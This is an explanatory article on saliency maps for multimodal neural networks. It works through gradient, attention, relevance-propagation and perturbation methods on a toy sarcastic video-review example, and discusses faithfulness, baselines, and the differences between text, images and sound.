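# Saliency explanations of multimodal neural networks, and whether they give interpretability without lost accuracy

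## What does a saliency map of a multimodal network claim to show?

A saliency map is a visual explanation of a single prediction from a neural network. It scores each part of the input, such as a word, a second of sound or a patch of an image, by how much that part mattered to the output. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap or highlighting. A multimodal network predicts from two or more kinds of input, called modalities, such as text, audio and images. The best-known examples are vision-language models, which take images and text and usually output text. Other multimodal networks estimate a speaker's mood from face and voice, or combine an X-ray with a doctor's notes. These networks contain too many interacting numbers for anyone to trace a prediction through them, so researchers use saliency maps to get a partial view of what it depended on.

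### From a video to a prediction

A multimodal network might be trained to tell whether a short video review of a kettle is praise or complaint. The video supplies a transcript, a soundtrack and a series of frames, and a separate component, called an encoder, handles each of them. The text encoder splits the transcript into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The audio encoder does the same for short stretches of sound, and the image encoder for patches of each frame. The network then combines the vectors and computes a score that is positive for a complaint and negative for praise. During training, an algorithm compares the network's scores for many videos with the right answers and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the errors. Nobody writes rules about smiles or sarcasm, so the score can't be explained by looking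 up a rule.

Suppose the reviewer says "Great, just what I needed" in a weary voice. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) uses a similar case, in which the transcript is positive but a sarcastic tone in the audio makes the verdict negative. Whether a network can get this right depends a good deal on where it combines its inputs.

One option is late fusion, in which each modality has its own predictor and the network combines the finished predictions by a rule such as an average or a majority vote. *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* (Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha, 2021) describes this method. If the text predictor gives −2, the audio predictor +1 and the image predictor +0.4, the average is −0.2, and the network classifies the sarcastic review as praise. The mistake is easy to trace because the weight of each modality in the decision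 is visible, which *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts as a feature of late fusion. The drawback of averaging is that the audio score for the weary voice can partly offset the text score for the word "great", but the voice can't change the text score itself.

The alternative to late fusion is to mix the representations inside the network. Early fusion joins the features of the modalities before the main computation starts, and intermediate fusion (Joshi and colleagues call it hybrid) merges them in the layers in between. Later layers then work on vectors that combine information from the words and the voice. In the audio-visual language models that *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) examines, audio tokens and video tokens enter a single language model and exchange information at each layer. The audio tokens have usually mixed with their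 neighbours even earlier, inside the audio encoder. A network of this kind can learn that praise in a weary voice is a complaint. But the mixing also causes most of the difficulty in explaining multimodal networks, because by the last layer there may be no number that belongs to the voice alone, and each modality's contribution can no longer be read off as simply as in late fusion.

### Gradients and attention weights

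Many saliency methods build on one of two quantities that researchers can get from a network without retraining it.

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. If raising the loudness at second three by 0.01 raises the complaint score by 0.02, the gradient at that point is 2. Training uses gradients with respect to the network's internal numbers, which backpropagation computes efficiently in one pass backwards from the output. Continuing that pass to the input gives a gradient for every pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used these gradients to make saliency maps for image classifiers. They interpreted large gradients as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most.

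A gradient saliency map describes only how the network's score responds to small changes around one particular input, and it is easy to overinterpret. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. The gradient can also miss an important input when the score has levelled off. If a voice already sounds so weary that more weariness would not change the score, the gradient for the voice is near zero, even though the voice determined the result. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raise this objection to plain gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

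Attention weights come from the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. When a transformer updates the vector at one position, an attention component takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The attention weights are the weights in this average, and they add up to one. When updating "great", a component might give a weight of 0.7 to the part of the soundtrack with the sigh and a total of 0.3 to everything else. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, describe cross-attention as the form of this mechanism that links positions in different modalities.

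Attention weights show "where signals are routed, not whether they were decisive", as Agarwal puts it. An attention component can weight the sigh heavily, and later layers can then discard that information. Information also bypasses the attention components through skip-connections, which carry a vector forward around a layer. Kibria and colleagues point out that researchers have studied these connections much less than attention. Attention weights are still appealing as explanations because the network computes them anyway and they already look like a heatmap. *Towards Interpretability in Audio and Visual Affective Machine Learning* (Johnson, Hakobyan and Drimalla, 2023) classes attention-based networks as interpretable by design, while noting that their value as explanations is under debate.

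### What a score is relative to

The most direct way to make a saliency map is to hide parts of the input and see how the model's output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes doing this with an image classifier.

For the kettle video, one could mute the soundtrack one second at a time and note how far the complaint score falls. Muting replaces that second with silence, and any other way of removing a part also has to replace it with something. The replacement, which represents the part's absence, is called the baseline input.

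Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution, the number a method assigns to one part of the input for one prediction, relative to a baseline input. They justify this by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. They propose a black image as the baseline for object recognition, a vector of zeros for text, and in general an input on which the prediction is neutral. Many methods are designed for completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. The formulas differ, but the attributions are read the same way. An attribution of +0.5 on the sigh means that, compared with silence and under this method's way of dividing up the difference, the sigh added half a point to the complaint score.

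A different baseline may well give a different number. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose pixels get no attribution against a black baseline image because they do not differ from it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the baseline has to be a possible input, so a real value can coincide with the placeholder for a missing one. The same can happen with sound. If the reviewer pauses before "great", the pause may be what makes the line sarcastic, but it gets no attribution against a baseline of silence.

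### Which part, which modality, or both together

People look to saliency maps for answers to three different questions, and an answer to one is often no answer to the others.

Most saliency maps are meant to show which words, seconds or patches mattered within a modality, not how much each modality mattered. Software often rescales each heatmap to the full colour range, so the brightest patch of a video frame looks equally bright whether the frames determined the network's output or barely affected it. With this scaling, readers can't compare the influence of the transcript and the frames by looking at their heatmaps side by side.

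Conversely, knowing which modality mattered more does not show which parts of it the prediction relied on. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that takes a chest X-ray and a written report and predicts a collapsed lung, although the report rules one out. Learning that the image outweighed the report narrows the search but does not establish a fault, because the image might be the better evidence. Only a region-level explanation reveals that the classifier relied on a shortcut, a medical tube visible in the X-ray.

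Then there is the question of whether the modalities acted together. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, use a definition from statistics. Two parts of the input interact if no sum of one function of the first part and another function of the second reproduces the network's output. An effect of this sort between modalities is a cross-modal interaction. Invented scores for the kettle review make it concrete, with the frames held fixed:

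| Words | Voice | Complaint score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neutral | neutral | 0 |
| praise | neutral | −2 |
| neutral | weary | +1 |
| praise | weary | +3 |

On their own, the words of praise lower the score by 2 and the weary voice raises it by 1. If these effects simply added up, the sarcastic review would score −1, but it scores +3. The extra 4 points come from the combination of words and voice. A map with one number per part cannot show this joint effect separately. If its attributions are complete, the 4 points must be assigned to the words, to the voice, or to some split between them, and a reader cannot tell how much of a bright patch was a joint effect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) state in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that work treating heatmaps as explanations assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently. They do not endorse this assumption,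 which fails for the sarcastic review. Some methods score pairs of parts instead, but they produce a much longer list of numbers.

### Explaining afterwards, and explaining truly

Saliency maps are usually post-hoc explanations, meaning that a method computes them after training without changing the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, says that text highlighting applies so broadly because it requires no modification or retraining. An interpretable-by-design model instead has a structure that limits it to computations a person can follow. Johnson and colleagues give linear models with few inputs and simple decision trees as examples. For the kettle review, such a model might add up fixed points for a few features, such as the number of praise words and the liveliness of the voice, and anyone could redo the sum by hand. However, *The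 Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that a linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

A post-hoc map is a separate description of the network, and it can be wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing the two because an explanation can have either without the other.

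In Agarwal's clinical example, a network predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical note. The prediction depends on the phrase "common cold" in the note, and the X-ray plays no part. Yet a heatmap highlights the lungs on the X-ray, and separate highlighting marks symptoms in the note. Both look right because a doctor checking for pneumonia would also examine the lungs and symptoms, so the heatmap is plausible but unfaithful. A clinician who trusts it will believe that the image confirmed the diagnosis. This is worse than having no heatmap because it removes a reason to look again.

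The clinician also cannot catch the error by studying the map more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who already knew how the model reached its prediction would not need the explanation, so people who do need it can judge only how plausible it is. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and prefer to ask whether one is faithful enough for a given model, task or input.

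The same distinction bears on the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. According to *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), restricting a model to forms that people can follow leaves fewer models to choose from, and the best of those may predict less well. Others, including *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), dispute that this loss is general. Post-hoc methods avoid it because they explain a finished network without changing its predictions. This preserves what Murdoch and colleagues call predictive accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee descriptive accuracy, the degree to which an interpretation captures what the model has learned. The pneumonia network's diagnoses would be just as accurate if its heatmap were false.

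## How are saliency maps computed?

Saliency methods fall into four families. Some use gradients, some pass the prediction back through the network's layers, some follow attention weights, and some change the input and run the network again. They differ in how much access to the network and how much computation they need. They also measure different things, so two maps of the same prediction can disagree without either being wrong.

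The sarcastic kettle review is small enough to show this with numbers. Let w be 0 for neutral words and 1 for praise, and let v be 0 for a neutral voice and 1 for a weary one. The formula

f(w, v) = −2w + v + 4wv

then reproduces all four invented scores, including +3 for praise in a weary voice. The baseline input is neutral words in a neutral voice, which scores 0. Values between 0 and 1 stand for fainter praise or slighter weariness.

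### Gradients

Simonyan and colleagues started from a model that multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The size of a pixel's weight in such a model shows how much the pixel counts. A deep network is more complicated, but a weighted sum approximates it for inputs close to a given image. The weights in that approximation are the gradients ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f is the model's score and xᵢ is one number in the input. A colour pixel has three of these numbers, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value among the three gradients, so a pixel can appear bright in their maps even if increasing its value would lower the score. The computation takes one forward pass (an ordinary prediction) and one backward pass, and it requires access to the network's internals.

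For the sarcastic review, the gradient is −2 + 4v = 2 for the words and 1 + 4w = 5 for the voice. These two numbers need not add up to the score.

A common next step is to multiply each gradient by the input value, a method called gradient times input. In a plain weighted sum, the product is exactly what each input contributes. In the kettle formula, the products are 2 and 5. They add up to 7, although the score is only 3, because the joint effect of 4 points is counted twice, once for the words and once for the voice.

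Gradient times input, like the plain gradient, fails where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline x = 0.

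Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the straight line travelled so far, and the integral is the average gradient along that line. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output. The method is complete in general because adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change.

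Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total attribution within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output and adding points if the two differ. This check detects numerical error but not a badly chosen baseline, because the exact attributions add up to the change in output for any baseline.

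For the kettle review, the gradient for the words is −2 + 4α along the line, which rises from −2 to +2 and averages 0. The gradient for the voice is 1 + 4α, which averages 3. The voice therefore gets all 3 points and the words get none, so a heatmap would leave "great" blank. The words do affect the score, but their attribution is zero because praise lowers the score on the first half of the line and raises it by the same amount on the second half.

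A different path would divide the score differently. If the words change first and the voice second, the words get −2 and the voice +5, which is also complete. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to inputs with interchangeable roles. Some later work, such as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), replaces the straight line with other paths, which keep completeness but can lose this symmetry.

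Gradient maps of real networks also tend to look speckled, because the gradient fluctuates sharply between nearly identical inputs. A common fix is to add random noise to several copies of the input and average their gradients, which requires one forward and one backward pass per copy. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) apply both this averaging and integrated gradients to audio, images and three-dimensional scans. They take gradients with respect to wavelet coefficients, which describe patterns at different scales, such as a sudden burst of sound or a fine texture. This works because gradients can be taken with respect to any numerical description of the input that software can convert back into the input.

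### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Pixel gradients have another weakness, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) describe in *Grad-CAM*. In a photo of a cat and a dog, the pixel-level map for "cat" can look almost the same as the map for "dog". Their method works with a late layer of a convolutional network instead. Such a network slides many small pattern detectors across the image, and each detector produces a channel map, a coarse grid showing how strongly its pattern is present at each place. In late layers the patterns are often object parts. Grad-CAM computes

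cₖ = average over all grid positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ

map = ReLU(Σₖ cₖAₖ)

where y is the score of the chosen class, Aₖ is the k-th channel map, and cₖ is the weight that the method gives this channel.

Suppose a layer has only two channels, with maps [[1,0],[0,0]] and [[0,0],[0,2]] and weights for "cat" of 0.5 and −0.25. The first pattern is present at the top left and the second, more strongly, at the bottom right. Multiplying each map by its weight and adding gives [[0.5,0],[0,−0.5]]. ReLU then sets the negative number to zero, so the finished map is [[0.5,0],[0,0]].

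The discarded −0.5 was as large in magnitude as the value that was kept, and it meant that the second pattern, perhaps a dog's muzzle, counted against "cat" at the bottom right. In the finished map, this corner looks the same as the two corners where neither detector found anything. Selvaraju and colleagues set negatives to zero to make the map pick out the chosen object, since negative regions probably belong to other objects. When they left this step out, the error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. The step therefore helps to find the cat, but the missing corner may be the most useful part for someone who wants to know why the network was unsure about the cat.

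One can recover it by reversing the signs of the gradients. The weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map becomes [[0,0],[0,0.5]]. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing the highlighted content should make the network more confident in "cat".

The same procedure works for any output with a gradient, including an answer to a question about an image. Selvaraju and colleagues gave a question-answering network a photo of a fire hydrant and asked for its colour. The map for the answer "red" highlights the red lower part, the map for "yellow" highlights the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. The method gives no scores to the question's words, because it only scores the layer with the channel maps. The maps are also coarse, often 14 by 14 cells, and can miss thin objects such as bicycles. Computing a map takes only one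 forward pass and part of a backward pass.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, goes all the way back to the input. It treats the output score as a quantity of relevance and hands it back one layer at a time, keeping the total the same. If neuron k has relevance Rₖ, each neuron i that feeds into it receives

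Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the strength of its connection to k. Take a neuron with relevance 6 and two inputs that contributed 4 and −1 to it. The contributions sum to 3, so the inputs receive 6 × 4/3 = 8 and 6 × (−1)/3 = −2, which again make 6. A neuron that feeds several others adds up what it receives from each.

Negative attributions are evidence against the prediction, and the method keeps them, whereas Grad-CAM discards them. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* shows them on tissue images, with pixels that support a class in red and pixels that contradict it in blue. The attributions add up to the output, so they are contributions relative to a score of zero, which Bach and colleagues interpret as the point where the classifier is most uncertain.

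The division fails when contributions cancel and the sum is close to zero, so implementations add a small number ε to the denominator. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have found this ε-rule equivalent to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, if ε is ignored.

Keeping total relevance constant does not determine how to divide it. For example, Bach and colleagues give a rule that conserves relevance but never gives an input the opposite sign to the output, so it cannot identify counter-evidence. Each type of layer also needs its own rule, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions of the method for transformers left out the layers between the attention components.

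Attention is especially awkward for relevance propagation because it multiplies the attention weights by the vectors they average, and both depend on the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two solutions. One holds the attention weights fixed and passes all relevance to the vectors. The other gives half to each factor. Halving can give different results for the same function, depending on how the multiplications are grouped. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, the factor 4 receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the factor 2 receives 12 and the others 6 each. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give 8 to each factor either way.

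### Attention

Raw attention weights need only an ordinary forward pass to compute, but each weight describes a single layer. By the upper layers, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Above the third layer, its attention weights were almost uniform, although the right answer depended mainly on one noun.

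Their method, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the original words. For each layer it averages the weights over the attention components, called heads, and mixes in the skip-connection:

Â = 0.5W + 0.5I

W is the matrix of averaged attention weights, with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it attends to. The identity matrix I represents what each position carries over from itself. Rollout is the matrix product Âₙ × … × Â₂ × Â₁ over all n layers.

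Suppose that the position of "great" has an attention weight of 0.8 on a sigh and 0.2 on itself in layer 1, and 0.2 on the sigh and 0.8 on itself in layer 2. The sigh's position attends only to itself. Including the skip-connection halves the sigh's weights to 0.4 in layer 1 and 0.1 in layer 2, and raises the weight of "great" on itself in layer 2 to 0.9. Rollout computes the sigh's contribution from layer 1 as 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and adds 0.10 from layer 2. The total is 0.46, while the sigh's raw weight in the last layer is only 0.2.

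The arithmetic is correct, but it describes a simplified network. The equal split between attention and skip-connection is an assumption, and You and colleagues object that rollout leaves out the vectors that attention averages and the layers in between. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation under an approximation, not of how the network's vectors really change. Rollout also doesn't use any particular answer in its calculation, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that it gives the same map whichever class scores highest. For the kettle review, the maps for "complaint" and "praise" would be identical.

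Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, tie the map to one answer and add rules for attention between modalities. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

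The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and ⁺ means setting negative values to zero. Suppose two attention heads attend to a sigh and the sound of boiling water. The first head has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and gradients of 0.2 and −0.4, so the products are 0.14 and −0.12, and the negative one is set to 0. The second head has weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and gradients of 0.6 and 0, which gives 0.06 and 0. Averaged over the two heads, the sigh scores 0.10 and the boiling water 0. Averaging the raw weights instead would rank the boiling water higher, by 0.6 to 0.4.

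The method then keeps running tables of relevance. For text t and image i there are four of them. Rᵗᵗ and Rⁱⁱ record how relevant the positions within a modality are to one another, and they start as identity matrices because each position initially contains only itself. Rᵗⁱ records how relevant each image patch is to each text position, Rⁱᵗ records the reverse, and both start at zero. When text positions read from other text positions, the updates are

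Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + Ā·Rᵗᵗ

Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + Ā·Rᵗⁱ

The second line is needed because words pass on what they have already taken from the image. If "colour" has absorbed a patch of red paint and "hydrant" then reads from "colour", the patch becomes relevant to "hydrant" too. When text positions read from image patches, the updates are

Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ·Ā·R̄ⁱⁱ

Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + Ā·Rⁱᵗ

The tables on either side of Ā in the first line account for earlier mixing within each modality. The bar marks a table rescaled so that a position's relevance to itself counts as much as all the relevance it has gathered from other positions. The last line accounts for the text information that a word gets back when it reads from a patch that has already read from the words. When the image reads from the text, the same rules apply with the two modalities swapped.

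Many networks add an extra token from which they compute the final answer. The saliency map consists of that token's rows in the finished tables, one for the words and one for the patches. If a network puts words and patches into one sequence and uses only attention within it, only the first update rule is needed. The method requires a forward and a backward pass, and the software only has to read out the attention components, whereas relevance propagation needs a custom rule for every layer. But these maps, like Grad-CAM's, contain no evidence against the answer, because the method removes negative products in every layer.

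### Changing the input

Perturbation methods need no access to the network's internals, so they work through a commercial interface as long as it returns a score or a probability.

Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* introduced for image classifiers, removes one part at a time:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x without part i)

In the kettle review, removing the words lowers the score from 3 to 1 and removing the voice lowers it from 3 to −2, so the occlusion scores are 2 and 5. They match the gradients only because the kettle formula is linear in each variable separately. In the example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the function levels off, occlusion gives 1 and the gradient gives 0.

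An occlusion score measures whether a part is necessary given everything else in the input. If the reviewer says both "great" and "perfect", removing either word may change nothing, so both can score near zero although together they decide the prediction. The scores also depend on the size of the removed part. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. The method needs one forward pass for the intact input and one for each removed part, or 65 for a grid of 8 by 8 cells.

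Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, remove many parts at once, at random. A pixel's score is the average output over all the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible:

score(λ) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1] ≈ Σⱼ f(x ⊙ Mⱼ)·Mⱼ(λ) / (N·E[M])

λ is a pixel, M is a random mask with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "remove", and N is the number of masks. Masking single pixels independently could disturb the network in odd ways and would require a huge number of samples. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw small, coarse masks, enlarge them with soft edges and shift them by a random amount. The soft edges leave some pixels only dimmed, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the score is exactly an average over visible pixels only if one ignores this step.

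If random masks keep the words and the voice half the time each, the words score (−2 + 3)/2 = 0.5 and the voice scores (1 + 3)/2 = 2. A part that has no effect would also score 0.5, because that is the average over all four combinations. A RISE score therefore means little by itself and has to be compared with the other scores on the map. The method also takes a lot of computation, which *AnswerMap* (2026) puts at 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes per map.

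LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, uses random variations of the input too, but fits a simple model to the results. For inputs divided into parts, it finds the coefficients β that minimise

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢzᵢ]²

over the sampled variations z. Each zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if not, and π(z) gives more weight to variations that resemble the original. The coefficients are the saliency scores. With equal weights for all four versions of the kettle review, the best fit gives 0 for the words and 3 for the voice. The more the fit favours versions close to the original, the nearer the coefficients come to occlusion's 2 and 5. So the scores depend partly on what counts as close, which is a setting that the user chooses. For images, LIME usually treats patches of similar neighbouring pixels as its parts, and Petsiuk and colleagues object that these patches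 may not match the regions that matter.

Shapley values come from the economics of sharing costs. Start from the baseline input, add the parts one by one in some order, and note how much the output changes when part i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [f(earlier parts and i) − f(earlier parts)]

If the words are added first, they change the score by −2, and the voice then adds 5. If the voice is added first, it adds 1, and the words then add 2. Averaged over both orders, the words contribute 0 and the voice contributes 3. These averages are complete, meaning they sum to the full score, because every order ends at that score. The same calculation can treat a whole modality as one part, so it can be used to compare modalities.

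Shapley values agree with integrated gradients here, but the two can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues take a network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and compare inputs of 1 and 3 with a baseline where both are 0. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values attribute half to each input, because neither raises the output until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Both results are correct under their own definitions, and both satisfy completeness, so completeness can't be used to choose between them.

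The number of orders grows so fast that exact Shapley values can be computed only for inputs with a few parts. Even sampling one order takes one forward pass per part, or 10,000 for the pixels of a 100 by 100 image. *AtMan* (2023) estimates that LIME and the widely used Shapley-based method SHAP require several hundred thousand forward passes, and calls them impractical for large language models. Dividing the input into fewer, larger parts requires fewer passes but makes the map coarser.

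Another method shows the model each part on its own, to test whether that part is sufficient for the output. *AnswerMap* does this for vision-language models by cutting an image into horizontal and vertical strips, so that a map of 8 by 8 cells needs only 16 forward passes. The kettle review shows how this differs from occlusion, which tests whether a part is necessary. The weary voice alone scores +1, which is already a complaint, so the voice is sufficient for the verdict. It is also necessary, since the score without it is −2. The words are not necessary, because removing them lowers the score but leaves the verdict unchanged, and they are not sufficient, because on their own they would make the review count as praise.

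The table below groups the methods by what their scores mean. The last column gives the scores of the words and the voice in the sarcastic review. A dash means that these scores would depend on the network's internal structure.

| What a score means | Method | Access needed | Passes for one map | Words, voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local sensitivity | Plain gradient | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2, 5 |
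| Local sensitivity times the strength of a detected pattern | Grad-CAM | One layer's activations and gradients | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | – |
| Contribution relative to a baseline | Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward | 0, 3 |
| Contribution relative to a baseline | Shapley values | Output only | 1 forward per part for each sampled order | 0, 3 |
| Contribution relative to a score of zero | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Every layer | 1 forward, 1 backward | – |
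| Routing of information | Attention rollout | Attention weights | 1 forward | – |
| Routing of information, weighted by gradients | Method of Chefer and colleagues | Attention weights and their gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | – |
| Necessity | Occlusion | Output only | 1 forward, plus 1 per part | 2, 5 |
| Average effect of a part in similar inputs | LIME | Output only | 1 forward per sample | 0, 3 with equal weights |
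| Average output while a part is visible | RISE | Output only | Thousands of forward passes | 0.5, 2 |

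## What changes between text, sound, images and generated answers?

In the kettle example, the input came in ready-made parts, the words and the voice, and each part had a neutral version, or baseline, to compare it with. For real inputs, someone has to choose both the parts and the baselines, and a choice that makes sense for text may not work for images or sound. Models that write an answer are harder still to explain, because they make a separate prediction for every word and use the words already written as input.

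### Text

Most saliency methods for text score tokens, which are not always whole words. If a model splits "disappointing" into "disappoint" and "ing", the map has two scores where a reader would want one. If the attributions are complete, as with integrated gradients, the two scores can be added. Adding doesn't work for occlusion, because removing either piece alone may destroy the word's meaning, and the sum then counts the same effect twice.

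Hiding a token is awkward too, because no word stands for a missing word. Software can delete the token, replace it with a special placeholder or set its vector to zero, but each option tends to leave a sentence that nobody would write. Without "needed", the kettle review becomes "Great, just what I". If the complaint score then changes, the map shows the same number whether the word mattered or the network responded erratically to a fragment unlike anything in its training data.

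Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2022), in *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation*, trace a related problem to the assumption that input features are independent. Methods that average over random variations of an input usually vary each feature separately, although neighbouring words or pixels depend on one another. Their method draws variations that keep the correlations found in real data, and when only part of the input varies, it draws that part to fit the rest. In the kettle review, the analogous step would be to fill the gap with words that suit the sentence, such as "wanted". "Just what I wanted" reads naturally but means the same as the original, so "needed" would score close to zero. That score would show only that the exact word was replaceable, and the phrase might still have decided the verdict.

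### Images

Methods that hide parts of an image rarely work pixel by pixel. They use square patches or, as LIME does, patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, point out that small regions can split up an object so that its fragments give unstable evidence, while large ones merge the object with bits of background. To show a model only the regions in a set S, they use the formula

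x_S = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x₀

where x is the image, m is 1 inside the chosen regions and 0 elsewhere, and x₀ is the baseline image.

Filling a region of a photo with plain grey removes its colour, texture and outline, but adds sharp edges that were not in the photo. Filling it with a blurred copy avoids most of these edges but keeps the colours and rough layout, so it hides only fine detail. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) use both fills to test saliency maps in *WISH*. They replace regions with the dataset's average pixel value when they remove evidence, and start from a blurred image when they restore it.

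The choice of baseline can reverse which part of an image looks more important. Suppose a model recognises a lemon tree, and the yellow of a lemon adds 2 points to its score, the lemon's outline adds 1, and the fine texture of the leaves adds 1.5. Covering the lemon with grey lowers the score by 3 points and covering the leaves lowers it by 1.5, so the lemon is brighter on the map. Blurring the lemon lowers the score by only 1 point, because the yellow survives, while blurring the leaves still lowers it by 1.5, so the leaves are now brighter. A reader who doesn't know the baseline can't tell whether the map shows everything the lemon contributed or only the contribution of its sharp detail.

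An explanation that scores patterns instead of locations separates different kinds of detail in the same part of an image. In an example from Kasmi and colleagues, a classifier recognises an elephant by its trunk and ears, and their wavelet map scores the fine texture, contours and coarse edges there separately. A pixel map would have merged all three into one bright patch.

### Sound

A digital recording is a long list of samples of air pressure, often 16,000 per second for speech. A single sample means even less to a person than a single pixel. Many audio networks therefore take a spectrogram as input, a grid of time against frequency in which each cell holds the strength of one frequency at one moment. Saliency methods designed for images can score these cells with little change.

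The usual baseline for sound is zero, which on a waveform means silence, but silence need not be neutral for the network. Suppose the dissatisfied reviewers in the training data paused a lot, and the kettle network responds to silence as it would to a half-weary voice. In the earlier formula, f(w, v) = −2w + v + 4wv, silence then corresponds to v = 0.5. The baseline input scores 0.5 instead of 0, and integrated gradients give 1 point to the words and 1.5 to the voice. With a neutral voice as the baseline, they gave 0 and 3, so changing only the baseline takes "great" from no credit to two-thirds as much as the voice.

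A finished saliency map for sound is also hard to read. People can easily see that a heatmap covers a dog's ears, but few can recognise a sigh from a bright cell at 2,000 hertz in a spectrogram. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) observes that spectrograms are familiar to experts but difficult for laypeople, and Johnson and colleagues also say that reading them takes expert knowledge. *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023) notes that even clinicians who listen for murmurs have no training in spectrograms.

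One way to make a saliency map of sound easier to read is to add up the scores of all frequencies at each moment, which gives a curve of importance over time. *Diagrammatization and Abduction* uses such a curve as a simpler alternative to the full map, but the curve can't separate two sounds that happen together, such as a sigh and a boiling kettle. Another way is to cut the recording at word boundaries, so that each score belongs to a spoken word. This also avoids choosing an arbitrary segment length, which can affect maps made from fixed slices of time.

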